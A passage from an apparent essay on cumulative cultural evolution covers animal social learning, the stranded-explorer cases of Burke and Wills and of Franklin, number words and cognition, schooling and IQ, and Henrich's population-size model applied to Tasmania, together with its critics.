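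In *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) tested 35 children individually. Two of the researchers had worked on the original study. Each child had 20 minutes with the box, with only an encouraging experimenter present. Some reached the last stage without any teaching, gifts or example to copy. Solving the box therefore does not require cumulative culture in the strict sense, which covers only solutions that no individual could have invented alone.

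This result is also awkward for the cultural intelligence hypothesis. Working alone, some children solved in 20 minutes a physical puzzle that nearly all the chimpanzees had failed to solve in 30 hours. The children may have been better at solving problems, but they had also spent three or four years among doors, buttons and dials, so even a child who works alone brings a lot of cultural experience to the task.

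### Animals that learn what they did not invent

Some researchers think apes cannot copy the details of how to do something. According to this theory, a chimpanzee that sees another cracking nuts learns to pay attention to nuts and stones, then works out the technique itself. Ape traditions would then contain only behaviour that each ape could invent alone. To test this, researchers need a skill that animals fail to invent but can learn from others.

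van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, built a kind of vending machine for two groups of chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in, and push the drawer back to get peanuts. None of the 66 chimpanzees managed this in three months, even with about 75 balls lying around. Over another eight months, keepers found no balls inside the machines.

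The researchers then trained one female in each group. Over the next two months, 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill, each after being nearby for at least nine successful attempts. The more successes a chimpanzee had seen, the sooner it tended to learn. However, one chimpanzee, Renate, was nearby for 406 successes and never managed one herself.

Bumblebees can do something similar. In 2024 Alice Bridges and colleagues gave them a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red one to reach sugar water. Bees without a teacher never opened the box, even with 12 or 24 days of access. The researchers trained some bees by temporarily rewarding the first step as well, and then paired them with untrained ones. Five of the 15 untrained bees learned both steps, although they never received a reward for the first.

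These experiments weaken the claim that only humans can learn from others what they fail to work out alone. They do not show that apes or bees accumulate such skills, because humans invented both skills and taught them to the first animals. Van Leeuwen and colleagues leave open whether the chimpanzees copied the actions or only learned which objects mattered. Three months of failure also does not prove that a chimpanzee could never succeed alone.

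Different populations of wild chimpanzees have their own elaborate ways of cracking nuts, extracting honey and fishing for termites. The primatologist Christophe Boesch argues that each population added these techniques to a simpler shared repertoire. He may be right, but *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* points out that he infers this history from present differences. Bumblebees have less chance to accumulate techniques, because in most species the colony dies each year and only young queens survive the winter.

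### Culture that keeps finding new problems

Some animal traditions improve over generations, as the homing pigeons' routes did, but a route can get no shorter than a straight line. Morgan and Feldman therefore propose that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended. Derex (2026), in *Cumulative Culture*, defines open-endedness as a system's capacity to keep generating new and increasingly diverse results.

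The compass was improved in both ways. Polishing the magnetite spoon resembled the pigeons' improvements because it made better use of the same physical effect. Floating the needle and cancelling the ship's magnetism each made use of another effect. Each change also gave people new things to do. Once a compass could guide a ship, sailors had a use for a card with 32 points, which would have served no purpose on a divination spoon.

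Derex suggests that open-ended culture may depend on setting new goals, combining familiar parts in new ways and seeing analogies between different problems. These are ways of thinking as well as of learning from people. If other apes lack them, the cultural intelligence hypothesis is at best incomplete, because apes could become much better at copying and still soon run out of things worth copying.

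Open-endedness is hard to test because, in an experiment lasting a few months, a culture that develops slowly looks the same as one that has stopped developing. Human ancestors would have been hard to classify too, since they began making Acheulean hand axes about 1.7 million years ago and kept making broadly similar ones for more than a million years.

### A larger primate brain

The human brain is roughly three times as large as a chimpanzee's, but in most respects it is what one would expect of a primate brain of that size. *Scaling the human niche* (Hamilton, 2025) reviews counts by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues, who estimate that the human brain contains about 86 billion neurons. African elephants have more, but humans have the most neurons in the cortex of any species in the data. That cortical count is about what one would predict from the total number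 of neurons in the human brain.

This comparison by itself supports neither hypothesis, although people who debate the future of AI draw opposite lessons from it. More neurons could improve problem-solving of every kind. They could also be useful mainly for storing and using what other people know, in which case a large brain would benefit an animal less if it had little to learn from others. Neuron counts are also a poor guide to wiring, and a small change in wiring could alter what interests an infant.

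The toddlers in Herrmann's study provide a rough test of how brain size affects ability. By two and a half, a child's brain has reached most of its adult size and is more than twice as large as a chimpanzee's. Yet the chimpanzees did just as well on the physical tasks, so a larger brain does not automatically raise every score. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the children's brains were still developing and the tasks were simple. Extra neurons might matter more for planning a long journey than for finding food under a cup.

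### What took 300,000 years

Archaeology also helps separate the effects of brains from those of culture. The oldest fossils that many researchers assign to our species are about 300,000 years old, and some of those skulls held brains as large as ours. Nearly all technology is much younger. Farming began around 12,000 years ago, and Hamilton places most technological growth in the few centuries since the industrial revolution began in about 1760. If people had the necessary brains long before the technology, those brains were not enough to produce it quickly.

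In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Ivan Colagè and Francesco d'Errico date the first well-established appearance of 103 practices over the past 3.3 million years, from stone hammers to number symbols. Of these, 36 date from before 300,000 years ago, or about one every 83,000 years, and 52 date from the last 100,000 years, or about one every 1,900 years.

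Some of this acceleration may come from how archaeologists find and classify things. For example, the list counts 11 kinds of drawing, painting and carving separately, and all of them are recent. Colagè and d'Errico rated how well each practice survives in the ground and how easy it is to detect, and found no significant relationship between these ratings and the practice's age. This is some evidence against a preservation bias, but they could only rate practices that had left some trace. If people 500,000 years ago made baskets that all rotted away, the list would not include them.

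Colagè and d'Errico also estimated the simplest form of teaching or observation that would keep each practice going. They drew on modern attempts to make the tools, studies of living societies and the opinions of other experts. In their reconstruction, close observation was enough at first. From about 2 million years ago, skilled practitioners increasingly had to demonstrate on purpose, for instance by slowing their movements. Explanation became the main method between 400,000 and 200,000 years ago. After about 75,000 years ago, learners often had to master separate modules that they could use in more than one craft.

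Colagè and d'Errico found no abrupt change, so they reject the idea that a single biological change produced the modern human mind. But they estimate teaching from the practices themselves, so if tools gradually became more complicated, the estimated teaching would too. A single genetic change that slightly improved learning from others could also have had gradual effects.

The timing argument assumes that brains stayed the same while technology changed, which skulls can only partly confirm. Simon Neubauer and colleagues reported in 2018 that the brains of early *Homo sapiens* were already as large as ours but longer and less rounded, and that the modern shape appeared only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, so some of the early delay might have a biological cause. The argument is much stronger for recent millennia. The ancestors of Aboriginal Australians and Europeans separated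 more than 50,000 years ago, yet people in both groups learn to read, fly aircraft and write software. The capacity to learn these things almost certainly existed before the separation, tens of thousands of years before anyone could do them.

An engineer can do more than a chimpanzee partly because their brains differ and partly because the engineer inherits knowledge accumulated over thousands of generations. Around 300,000 years ago, people had fire, stone tools and wooden spears, while chimpanzees would have had termite-fishing sticks. Those people may have had brains much like the engineer's, but the gap between what the two species could do was far smaller than it is today.

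## What people can do without inherited knowledge

Comparing stranded explorers with local people shows what culture adds more clearly than comparing modern engineers with people who lived 300,000 years ago, whose brains may have been somewhat different. The explorers had the same kind of brain as the locals, and often a good education, but lacked the knowledge the locals had inherited.

### Burke and Wills at Cooper Creek

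In August 1860 Robert O'Hara Burke led an expedition out of Melbourne to cross Australia from south to north and back. On 21 April 1861 Burke, William Wills and John King returned from the north coast to their depot at Cooper Creek, in the desert interior. The men who had been waiting there had buried some supplies and left earlier that day. The three explorers tried to walk out to the south but found no water, so they had to live by the creek.

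The Yandruwandha already lived there. They ate fish from the waterholes, and when other food ran short they relied on nardoo, a small fern with leaves like clover. When the plant dies, it leaves hard spore cases on the dry mud. Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that stops the body from absorbing thiamine (vitamin B1), as the anthropologist Philip Clarke explains in a chapter of *The Yarli Project 2* (Milparinka Heritage and Tourism Association, 2023). People made the spore cases edible by pounding, washing and baking them.

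Wills, in *Journal of a trip from Cooper's Creek towards Adelaide*, describes how slowly the explorers learned about nardoo. On 7 May the Yandruwandha gave him and Burke as much fish and nardoo bread as they could eat. Three days later, Wills went looking for nardoo trees. Burke and King set out to ask the Yandruwandha how to find the plant, but they had moved camp. On 17 May King looked closely at what he had taken for clover and saw the nardoo seeds. The explorers boiled the seeds at first because they had nothing to pound them with, and later found a pounding stone at some empty huts.

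By 20 June the three of them were living on nardoo alone and together ate four to five pounds a day. "I cannot understand this nardoo at all," Wills wrote. He had a good appetite and enjoyed the food, but he was too weak to stand. He and Burke both died around the end of the month. King found the Yandruwandha, who fed him and let him travel with them until a relief party arrived in September. The long lack of thiamine had damaged King's nerves, and he never fully recovered.

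According to the National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills*, the two men died of malnutrition, accelerated by beriberi (thiamine deficiency), and the Yandruwandha avoided this by preparing nardoo in a way that removed the enzyme that breaks down thiamine. Other evidence makes it less clear that the explorers died because they did not know one crucial step. The Australian National Botanic Gardens' *Aboriginal Plant Use in SE Australia* describes people roasting the spore cases before grinding them, whereas an observer in Queensland in the 1890s saw people pound them first and then bake the dough. On 3 June the Yandruwandha served Wills a large bowl of raw nardoo paste, which they seemed to consider a delicacy. The explorers also cooked at least some of their nardoo, as bread or porridge.

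The Yandruwandha's diet may have mattered as much as their cooking. Edwin Welch, a member of the relief party, thought nardoo had little food value by itself, but in *The Tragedy of Cooper's Creek* he suggests that this mattered less to people who ate it with other foods. The Yandruwandha had fine fishing nets and knew where to go as the seasons changed. The explorers copied their use of nardoo but not the rest of their way of life.

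Two other members of the expedition, Myles Lyons and Alexander McPherson, did better. They got lost while carrying messages to Burke, and their Aboriginal guide, Dick, left them in the care of local people while he went for help. The two men lived for weeks on small amounts of nardoo flour. When Dick returned with a doctor, McPherson was searching the ground for nardoo and Lyons was baking cakes.

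### The cultural niche and the cognitive niche

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, call such episodes "the lost European explorer experiment". Their main example is Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition, which became trapped in the ice at King William Island in 1846. All 129 men died, mainly from starvation and scurvy. Inuit had raised children in the region for at least 700 years, as Boyd points out in *Culture*. When Roald Amundsen wintered on the same island from 1903, he deliberately learned from the Netsilik Inuit how to sew clothes from animal skins, catch seals and drive dogs. His expedition survived and became the first to complete the Northwest Passage, the sea route Franklin had been looking for.

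Boyd and colleagues describe some of the Inuit equipment that the British would have had to invent. The Inuit made parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur was the right thickness, and sewed waterproof boots with needles thinner than the thread. They carved stone lamps that burned seal fat. They had no good wood for bows, so they made short ones from driftwood and lashed a web of sinew to the back, since sinew withstands stretching better than wood does. Boyd and colleagues conclude that nobody is clever enough to work out all this alone. They think humans live in a "cultural niche", in which people survive by using methods they learn from others and that have improved over many generations. They add that small, isolated groups have lost useful tools and failed to reinvent them.

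Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, gives the main role to reasoning about cause and effect. Plants' poisons and animals' armour or speed evolve only over many generations, but humans can invent a trap or a way to remove a poison within a lifetime. Pinker's best example is how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. A cloud of insects shows which burrow is in use. The hunters fan smoke into it, watch where the smoke comes out and block those exits. On one occasion, after they had dug several holes without finding the animal, a hunter pushed a knotted vine down the burrow and twirled it while his companions listened for the knot through the ground. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo.

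Pinker accepts that people learn from one another. He says the Yanomamö inherited some of this method and improvised the rest. In his view, people produce the knowledge by reasoning and then use language to share it with little effort.

Boyd and colleagues reply that cheap copying does not by itself make a population better adapted. Suppose that a behaviour suited to local conditions is worth *b*, and that working it out costs *c*. Someone who works it out gets *b* − *c*. Someone who copies pays nothing, but benefits only if the copied behaviour still suits the conditions, which has probability *q*. While copiers are rare, they mostly copy people who have recently worked things out, so *q* is high and copying spreads. As people increasingly copy other copiers, more of the information is out of date and *q* falls. Copying stops spreading when

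*q* × *b* = *b* − *c*

If *b* is 10 and *c* is 3, this happens when *q* reaches 0.7. Everyone then gets 7, the same as if nobody had copied.

Culture can raise this average only if it also helps people produce better knowledge. It can do so if people keep small improvements, copy the most successful people, or copy only when a problem is too hard to solve alone. This is a good objection to the idea that culture only spreads the effort of discovery across many people. But the copiers in the simple model cannot tell whether what they copy still works. People who could reason about it would reject some outdated methods, so causal reasoning may be part of what makes culture useful.

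### What the explorers worked out

Burke's party reasoned well. They identified an unfamiliar plant, found a way to process it, let the wind blow the dust out of the seeds, and built up a store. Wills discovered that a large local bean was good to eat when boiled. He noticed that nardoo filled him without nourishing him, and guessed that he needed fat and sugar. He was right that something was missing, but it was thiamine, which chemists did not isolate until 1926. The deficiency also takes weeks to develop, so no particular meal would have seemed to cause it.

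They had little time to learn more. They arrived exhausted from crossing the continent and spent about ten weeks on or near the creek, part of that time trying to leave. Franklin's men had about two years in the ice, but they had brought food for three, so they had little reason to learn to hunt seals until their supplies ran low. Skilled hunters might also have struggled to feed 129 people there. Boyd and colleagues describe King William Island as rich in animals, but also say that the Central Inuit lived in small groups in a habitat that was unproductive even by Arctic standards.

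Burke also turned away people who could have helped. King's testimony, which Wills's father printed in *A Successful Exploration through the Interior of Australia from Melbourne to the Gulf of Carpentaria*, describes a night when the Yandruwandha brought nets of cooked fish. Burke knocked the nets out of their hands and told King to fire, because he feared they would always be at the camp if he was too friendly. King survived mostly because other people fed him, so his survival shows the value of their knowledge and kindness but doesn't show that he had learned to live as they did.

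Most famous cases of people trying to survive without local teachers ended in disaster. The Scottish sailor Alexander Selkirk survived alone on a Pacific island for more than four years from 1704, but he had a musket and tools, and earlier visitors had left goats there. He was the son of a shoemaker and tanner, and he made clothes from goatskin. He could manage without local teachers partly because the skills he brought suited the island.

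These cases are strong evidence that newcomers cannot quickly reinvent a whole way of life in a harsh place. They are weaker evidence about what healthy people could discover over many years, and they do not show how the local people's ancestors made their discoveries.

### Do people know why their methods work?

Boyd and colleagues expect many users of traditional technology not to know why it works. If reasoning had produced most of this technology and people had passed on their reasons, users should usually know. As an example, they cite food taboos in Fiji that stop pregnant and breastfeeding women from eating several kinds of sea animal that can contain dangerous toxins. The women share these taboos but explain them in quite different ways.

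*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* recounts Henrich's finding that people prepare manioc, a root crop that can release cyanide, by following a series of steps without understanding what each step is for. Poorly prepared manioc can harm people over years, so a cook who skipped a step might notice nothing wrong. The paper adds that reasons become valuable when conditions change, because someone who knows why a technique works can adapt it to new materials.

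Evidence about bows is more mixed. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes a study in which Jacob Harris, Boyd and Brian Wood interviewed skilled bow-makers among the Hadza, who hunt with bows in Tanzania, and compared their beliefs about bow design with the results of engineering research. A commentary, *Cultural evolution* (2021), concludes that sophisticated technology can evolve without people fully understanding how it works. But people can still use a partial understanding of a bow to improve it.

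The inventors of a method may also have known why it worked, even if today's users do not. Most people who take aspirin cannot explain how it works, but the chemists who developed it understood a good deal of chemistry. So users' ignorance shows that a method can survive without being understood, but it does not show that the method arose without understanding.

People can reason their way to simple tools. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* describes an experiment in which people planned and built baskets without instruction, and those working alone improved their designs over several attempts. The participants had presumably seen baskets before, however, so they did not have to come up with the idea of a basket.

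The two theories may each be right about different problems. Reasoning works well when results are quick and obvious, as when the armadillo hunters could hear at once whether the vine had reached the end of the burrow. People depend much more on inherited methods when harm is slow and has many possible causes, as with nardoo and manioc, because reasoning works badly in those cases.

### Counting without number words

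Stranded explorers lack many kinds of local knowledge at once. Researchers can study the absence of a single cultural tool in societies with few number words, because people there are otherwise fully educated in their own way of life.

The Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. In 2008 Michael Frank and colleagues showed Pirahã speakers ten objects and removed them one at a time. The speakers began using the word that researchers had translated as "one" when as many as six objects were left. The team then asked 14 adults to match the number of objects in a row. They did this almost perfectly when they could put one object next to each object in the row. They made more mistakes when the researchers hid the row first or dropped the objects one by one into a can. Their answers were still roughly right, but the errors grew with the number of objects.

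Peter Gordon reported in 2004 that Pirahã adults made mistakes even with simple matching. Caleb Everett and Keren Madora found the same in 2012, and pointed out that Madora had taught some invented number words in the village where Frank's team worked. A little exposure to number words may therefore have improved the villagers' results.

The Mundurukú, also in Brazil, have words for numbers up to about five, though they use the higher ones loosely. Pierre Pica and colleagues found in 2004 that the Mundurukú could judge which of two clouds of up to 80 dots had more nearly as well as French adults could. But they had trouble with exact subtraction when the starting number was more than about four, even if the answer was two or less.

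Comparisons between societies leave room for other explanations, such as differences in schooling or familiarity with tests. Benjamin Pitt, Edward Gibson and Steven Piantadosi (2022) therefore compared people within one society, the Tsimane' of Bolivia. Some Tsimane' adults can count indefinitely, while others know only part of the list of number words. The researchers asked 30 adults to make rows that matched other rows in number, and estimated the point at which each person switched from exact matching to approximation. People who knew only part of the list stopped matching exactly near the last number word they knew, and nobody's exact range went reliably beyond the number words they knew.

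This correlation does not prove that number words come first, because people who often handle exact quantities might learn more number words as a result. When Frank and colleagues kept English speakers from counting by giving them a verbal task to do at the same time, the speakers made the same kinds of mistakes as the Pirahã. Tasks that did not involve words had no such effect. The speakers still understood exact numbers, but they could not keep track of a large one without the words. People therefore still rely on number words after learning them, and the words do not replace the approximate sense of number.

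### Schooling and test scores

Researchers can measure the effect of missing school, which removes a larger but still partial share of inherited knowledge. Intelligence test scores average 100, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Children who stay in school longer tend to score higher, but schooling may not explain the whole difference, because children with higher scores are also more likely to stay.

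Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined 42 sets of data on more than 600,000 people from studies that tried to separate these effects:

| How the studies isolated schooling | Gain per extra year (IQ points) |
| --- | --- |
| Comparing people with similar earlier test scores | 1.2 |
| Comparing people before and after a law lengthened schooling | 2.1 |
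| Comparing children just either side of a school-entry birthday | 5.2 |

The average gain was 3.4 points per year of school. Nobody knows whether the gains keep adding up, so 12 years of school may not add the 41 or so points that multiplication would give. The birthday studies also tested children while they were still at school, so some of the gain may fade later. Higher scores do not necessarily mean better reasoning in general, since school may improve particular skills that the tests use.

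Average IQ scores have also risen over time, which psychologists call the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in many countries. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries and found that overall scores had risen by about 2.8 points a decade since 1909. Scores on reasoning about unfamiliar problems rose by about 4.1 points a decade, twice as fast as scores on acquired knowledge such as vocabulary.

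Genes cannot have changed enough to explain this rise. In Norway, where IQ scores rose and later fell, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found in 2018 that both trends also appeared among brothers, who share parents. But some of the rise probably came from better food and health rather than learning.

Flynn emphasised new habits of thought, citing interviews that the psychologist Alexander Luria conducted in Central Asia in the early 1930s. Luria told illiterate villagers that there were no camels in Germany and that a certain city was in Germany, then asked whether the city had camels. Some replied that they could not say because they had never been there. People with a little schooling usually concluded that the city had none. The villagers reasoned capably about things they knew, so they probably had the ability to reason but were not used to arguing from a stranger's premises.

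### Children who grew up without company

A child who grew up with no culture would offer one test of what people can do without inherited knowledge, though perhaps not the best one. In 1970 the authorities in Los Angeles County found a 13-year-old girl whom researchers called Genie. Her father had kept her in a bedroom since she was about 20 months old, often tied to a chair, and had beaten her for making noise. She could hardly speak. The linguist Susan Curtiss studied her for several years. Genie learned many words and put them together in phrases such as "applesauce buy store", but did not master ordinary English grammar. She did much better on some tests of visual and spatial ability.

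Genie's case cannot show what an ordinary brain does without culture. Her father deprived her of food, movement, affection and safety as well as language. A doctor had suspected a developmental disability when she was very young, and nobody could later establish whether he was right. After the research ended, she had more foster placements, suffered more abuse and lost some of her speech. The linguist Peter Jones has argued that later accounts made her grammar sound worse than Curtiss's original data did.

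Unlike Genie, a girl known as Isabelle caught up with other children after about two years of intensive teaching. The authorities in Ohio found her in 1938, when she was six, after she had spent years shut in a dark room with her mother, who was deaf and did not speak. Isabelle was much younger than Genie when she was found and had always had her mother's company, but a single case cannot show which of these mattered more.

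Stories of "feral" children, who supposedly grew up among animals, are even less reliable. Victor, whom villagers captured in southern France around 1800, learned to recognise some written words but hardly spoke. His family may have abandoned him because he was already disabled. The best-known account of children living with wolves, about two girls in India in the 1920s, depends largely on the testimony of the missionary who ran their orphanage. Later investigators have found strong signs that it was fabricated.

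Even a well-documented case of a child growing up alone would be hard to interpret, because inborn machinery needs ordinary input to develop. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one eye of newborn kittens closed for about three months. When they opened it, the eye itself worked, but few cells in the visual cortex responded to it, and the kittens were practically blind in that eye. Kittens don't learn to see with two eyes through culture, but they still need normal visual input to develop the ability. Similarly, a child who has never had company may lose abilities that would have developed in any affectionate family, however little that family knew.

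The Bucharest Early Intervention Project provides much better evidence about neglect. Its researchers randomly assigned 136 young children in Romanian orphanages either to foster families or to the care they would otherwise have received. At four and a half, the fostered children had an average IQ of about 81, compared with 73 for the others and 109 for children who had always lived with their own families. Because the assignment was random, the fostered children's higher scores show that family care helped. But families provide attention, conversation and security together, so the experiment does not measure the value of inherited knowledge.

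### What survives, weakens and disappears

The abilities that best survive the loss of cultural knowledge are those people can apply directly to what is in front of them. Adults without number words can still judge which of two crowds is larger and recognise sets of two or three. People in a strange place can still notice patterns, test foods and work out how to use a stone. All the adults in these studies grew up among other people, so the evidence does not show that people would have these abilities without any upbringing.

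Other abilities weaken without inherited knowledge. Less schooling lowers scores on tests of abstract reasoning, but people can still reason. Finding food in an unfamiliar place becomes slow and dangerous, though not always impossible. People with few number words can often match a row of objects exactly when they can see it, but have to approximate when they must remember it.

Without inherited knowledge, people lacked some abilities entirely, at least for as long as these cases lasted. Nobody reads without a writing system, and people with only a few number words cannot keep exact track of larger numbers in their heads. Franklin's sailors did not invent the Netsilik way of hunting seals through the ice, and Burke's party did not work out how to live on nardoo.

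It is harder to tell whether people can develop grammar without learning it from others. Genie did not master grammar, but she had been deprived of far more than language. Deaf children who have company but no language to learn from, like those who created Nicaraguan Sign Language, are a better test.

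## How a population comes to know more than any of its members

In ten weeks at Cooper Creek, Burke's party did not work out how to live there, and probably no Yandruwandha person ever worked it out alone. Sterelny (2023), in *Niche Construction, Cumulative Culture, and the Social Transmission of Expertise*, notes that a careful observer could discover almost any single fact that foragers know about their surroundings, but nobody could discover all of them in one lifetime. Foragers often recognise hundreds of kinds of plant, sometimes thousands, even as the plants change with the seasons.

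### Variation, copying, retention and recombination

Accumulation starts with variation. No two people make a fishing spear in exactly the same way, because they misremember, run out of the usual wood or try something new, such as cutting barbs into the point. *Beyond social learning* (Singh, Acerbi and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "guided variation" for those changes that people make with some intelligence, and which therefore succeed more often than random ones would.

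Selective copying then spreads the better versions. Young people who want to catch fish watch whoever catches the most, so more of them copy a good barb. Selection can work even when nobody chooses whom to copy. *How does stochasticity in learning impact the accumulation of knowledge* (Maisonneuve and Lehmann, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which children learn from a parent and from a random adult. People who happen to learn more are more likely to survive, have children and pass on what they know. In the model, luck in learning therefore raises the knowledge of the whole population by creating differences for selection to act on.

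Retention means enough people learn to make the barb before its inventor dies. The next generation can then start with a barbed spear and improve it.

Finally, people combine techniques they already have. In Sterelny's example, people who had made cord for snares could also use it for nets, bows, bags, fitted clothes and the bindings that hold a point on a shaft. The number of possible combinations grows quickly, since 10 techniques make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. Most pairs are useless, however, so a population with many techniques also has many more pairs to search through.

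### A model of imperfect copying

These steps do not always lead to improvement, because copying loses information. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a model to find out when the gains outweigh the losses. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. The result depends on three quantities:

- N is the number of people who can learn from one another.
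- α (alpha) is how far the typical learner falls short of the person they copy.
- β (beta) is how widely the learners' results spread.

Henrich assumed that learners' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, so a few learners do unusually well. In this distribution, the mean result is 0.577β above the most common one, and the best of N learners' results is, on average, β × ln N above the mean, where ln is the natural logarithm.

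By copying the best person instead of an average one, each generation gains β × ln N. It then loses α through imperfect copying, but gets back 0.577β because the lucky few pull up the average. The average skill therefore changes by

−α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

Skill holds steady when this is zero, which happens at a critical population of

N = e^(α/β − 0.577)

If α/β is 7, the critical population is e^6.423, or about 616. If α/β is 9, it is e^8.423, or about 4,550. The second skill is only a little harder by this measure, but sustaining it takes more than seven times as many people. Improvement depends on the rare learner who ends up better than the person they copied, about one in 1,100 with a ratio of 7 and about one in 8,100 with a ratio of 9.

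The table shows how much average skill changes per generation, in units of β.

| Learners | Easier skill (α/β = 7) | Harder skill (α/β = 9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | −0.21 | −2.21 |
| 800 | +0.26 | −1.74 |
| 5,000 | +2.09 | +0.09 |

A population of 800 would keep getting better at the easier skill while it lost the harder one. The loss would stop once people fell back on simpler methods that they could copy well enough. Less obviously, the model implies that mistakes help the population when they differ from person to person, because some of them turn out to be improvements. These mistakes increase β, while mistakes that everyone makes in the same way only increase α.

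### Tasmania

Henrich developed the model to explain a puzzle about Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land bridge and left a strait some 200 kilometres wide. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Aboriginal Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items. People across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing nets and spear-throwers.

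Some of the difference seems to reflect losses. At one Tasmanian site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared. Fish bones disappear from the record about 3,800 years ago, and later Tasmanians refused fish that Europeans offered them. But their stone tools became smaller and finer over the same period.

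A smaller N could account for both trends. Henrich started with an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians, left out children and older people, and counted only one sex because men and women did different work. That gives about 800 learners for any one skill, few enough to lose the harder skill in the table but not the easier one. He assumed that people everywhere have the same mental abilities, so the explanation does not depend on Tasmanian minds being different.

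Henrich also considered two other explanations for the loss of skills in Tasmania. The people of Tierra del Fuego, an even colder place, used nets, barbed spears, bows and sewn capes, which counts against the idea that nets and warm clothes were not worth the trouble in Tasmania's cold, wet climate. The other explanation is that the few people who knew a craft happened to die without passing it on. That could explain how Tasmanians lost a skill, but not why it stayed lost for thousands of years. In Henrich's model, people may reinvent a skill many times, but their successors lose it again.

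### Objections to the model

The anthropologist Dwight Read objected in 2006 that Henrich's result depends on learners copying the best person, and that Tasmanian tools were adequate for the food people needed to get. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, extended this criticism by citing studies in which people in small societies learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where everyone does so, population size has no effect on skill.

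Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the Tasmanian evidence. They argue that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Making one involved little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After Tasmanians stopped making them, they still wove baskets, built bark canoes and strung necklaces of pierced shells, all of which were probably harder. Henrich's longer list of losses includes things Tasmanians may never have had, and he acknowledges a suggestion that the early fish bones came from the stomachs of seals. If bone points are the only certain loss, Tasmania is poor evidence that small populations lose their most difficult skills.

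In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues defend the model and leave the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper. They argue that children first learn from their parents and later copy someone else if that person is clearly better. For example, Aka foragers in central Africa say they learned most skills from a parent, but young men learn to hunt elephants from great elephant hunters.

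They also point out that Henrich's original paper already allowed for learning from parents. If some learners copy the best person and the rest copy a parent, skill changes more slowly but the critical population stays the same. But this version of the equation assumes that children who copy their parents lose no skill on average. If half the learners copied a parent and lost as much skill as the others, the critical population for a ratio of 7 would rise from 616 to 616², or about 380,000. The defence is therefore much stronger if nearly everyone eventually gets a chance to learn from an expert.

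Islands offer a way to test the model, because the sea limits contact between populations. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten societies in Oceania and found that larger populations tended to have more kinds of tool, and more complicated ones. Hawaii had about 275,000 people and 71 kinds of tool, while Malekula had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds. The pattern had exceptions, though. Yap, with about 4,800 people, had 43 kinds, while the Trobriand Islands, with about 8,000, had only 19.

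Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that compared the effect of population size with that of at least one other factor, such as the risk of going hungry. Two, including Kline and Boyd's, supported the prediction, and six did not. Larger societies also tend to have more specialists, which neither of the two supporting studies took into account.

Henrich and colleagues reply that several of the six studies used much the same data, and that the studies counted the people in one community when N is the number of people who share knowledge, which may be far greater. Many of the groups studied lived in western North America, where baskets, bows and shell money passed between communities. The population counts are also unreliable. For one Californian group, two sources give 360 and 3,900 people. This criticism is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test. If nobody knows how many people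 were learning from one another, a failed prediction does not refute the theory and a successful one supports it only weakly.

Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide who can learn from whom. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues showed people how to make two tools on a computer, a simple one and a more complicated one that brought greater rewards. Small groups were much more likely than large ones to lose the complicated design. The experiment shows that having fewer people can cause a group to lose a complex skill, but its groups had only 2 to 16 members, so it doesn't show that 800 people are too few to keep making fishing nets.

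The anthropologist Adrian Bell found a more natural test in Tonga, where women were trying to learn a fine weaving technique that Tongans had lost after European contact. Their skill roughly followed the Gumbel curve. Bell used the curve to estimate α and β, and concluded that a population could plausibly lose such a technique if its teachers were not skilled enough.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

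Henrich's equation works the same way whether learners succeed through insight or luck. In 2019 experimenters tested whether a design can improve without its makers understanding it. They gave 140 university students in Lille a wheel that rolled down a one-metre sloping track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that the students could move in or out. It rolled fastest when the weights were close to the axle but slightly off balance, which helped it start.

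Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster. The next student in the chain saw the settings and times of the last two attempts, then had five attempts too. Across 14 chains of five students, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 124 metres an hour to 146, when the best possible was about 154. After their attempts, the students also predicted which wheel would win a race in each of ten pairs. The last students in the chains did no better on this test than the first.

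In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory of how the wheel worked and pass it on, but their wheels did not improve any faster. Most of the theories covered only one of the two principles or neither. Students who received a theory about one principle understood that principle better, but they tried fewer kinds of wheel and understood the other less well. A partly correct explanation can therefore stop people from noticing what it leaves out.

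The psychologist François Osiurak and his colleagues think such results underestimate technical reasoning, the ability to reason about how physical objects act on one another. They partly repeated the experiment in 2021 and found that understanding did improve along with the wheel. Even in the original experiment, the students favoured settings that would help the wheel start quickly, so they had useful intuitions even if they could not predict the result of every race. The original experiment shows that a design can improve without better theories, but not that the wheel would have improved as fast without those intuitions.

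### Knowing what makes sense

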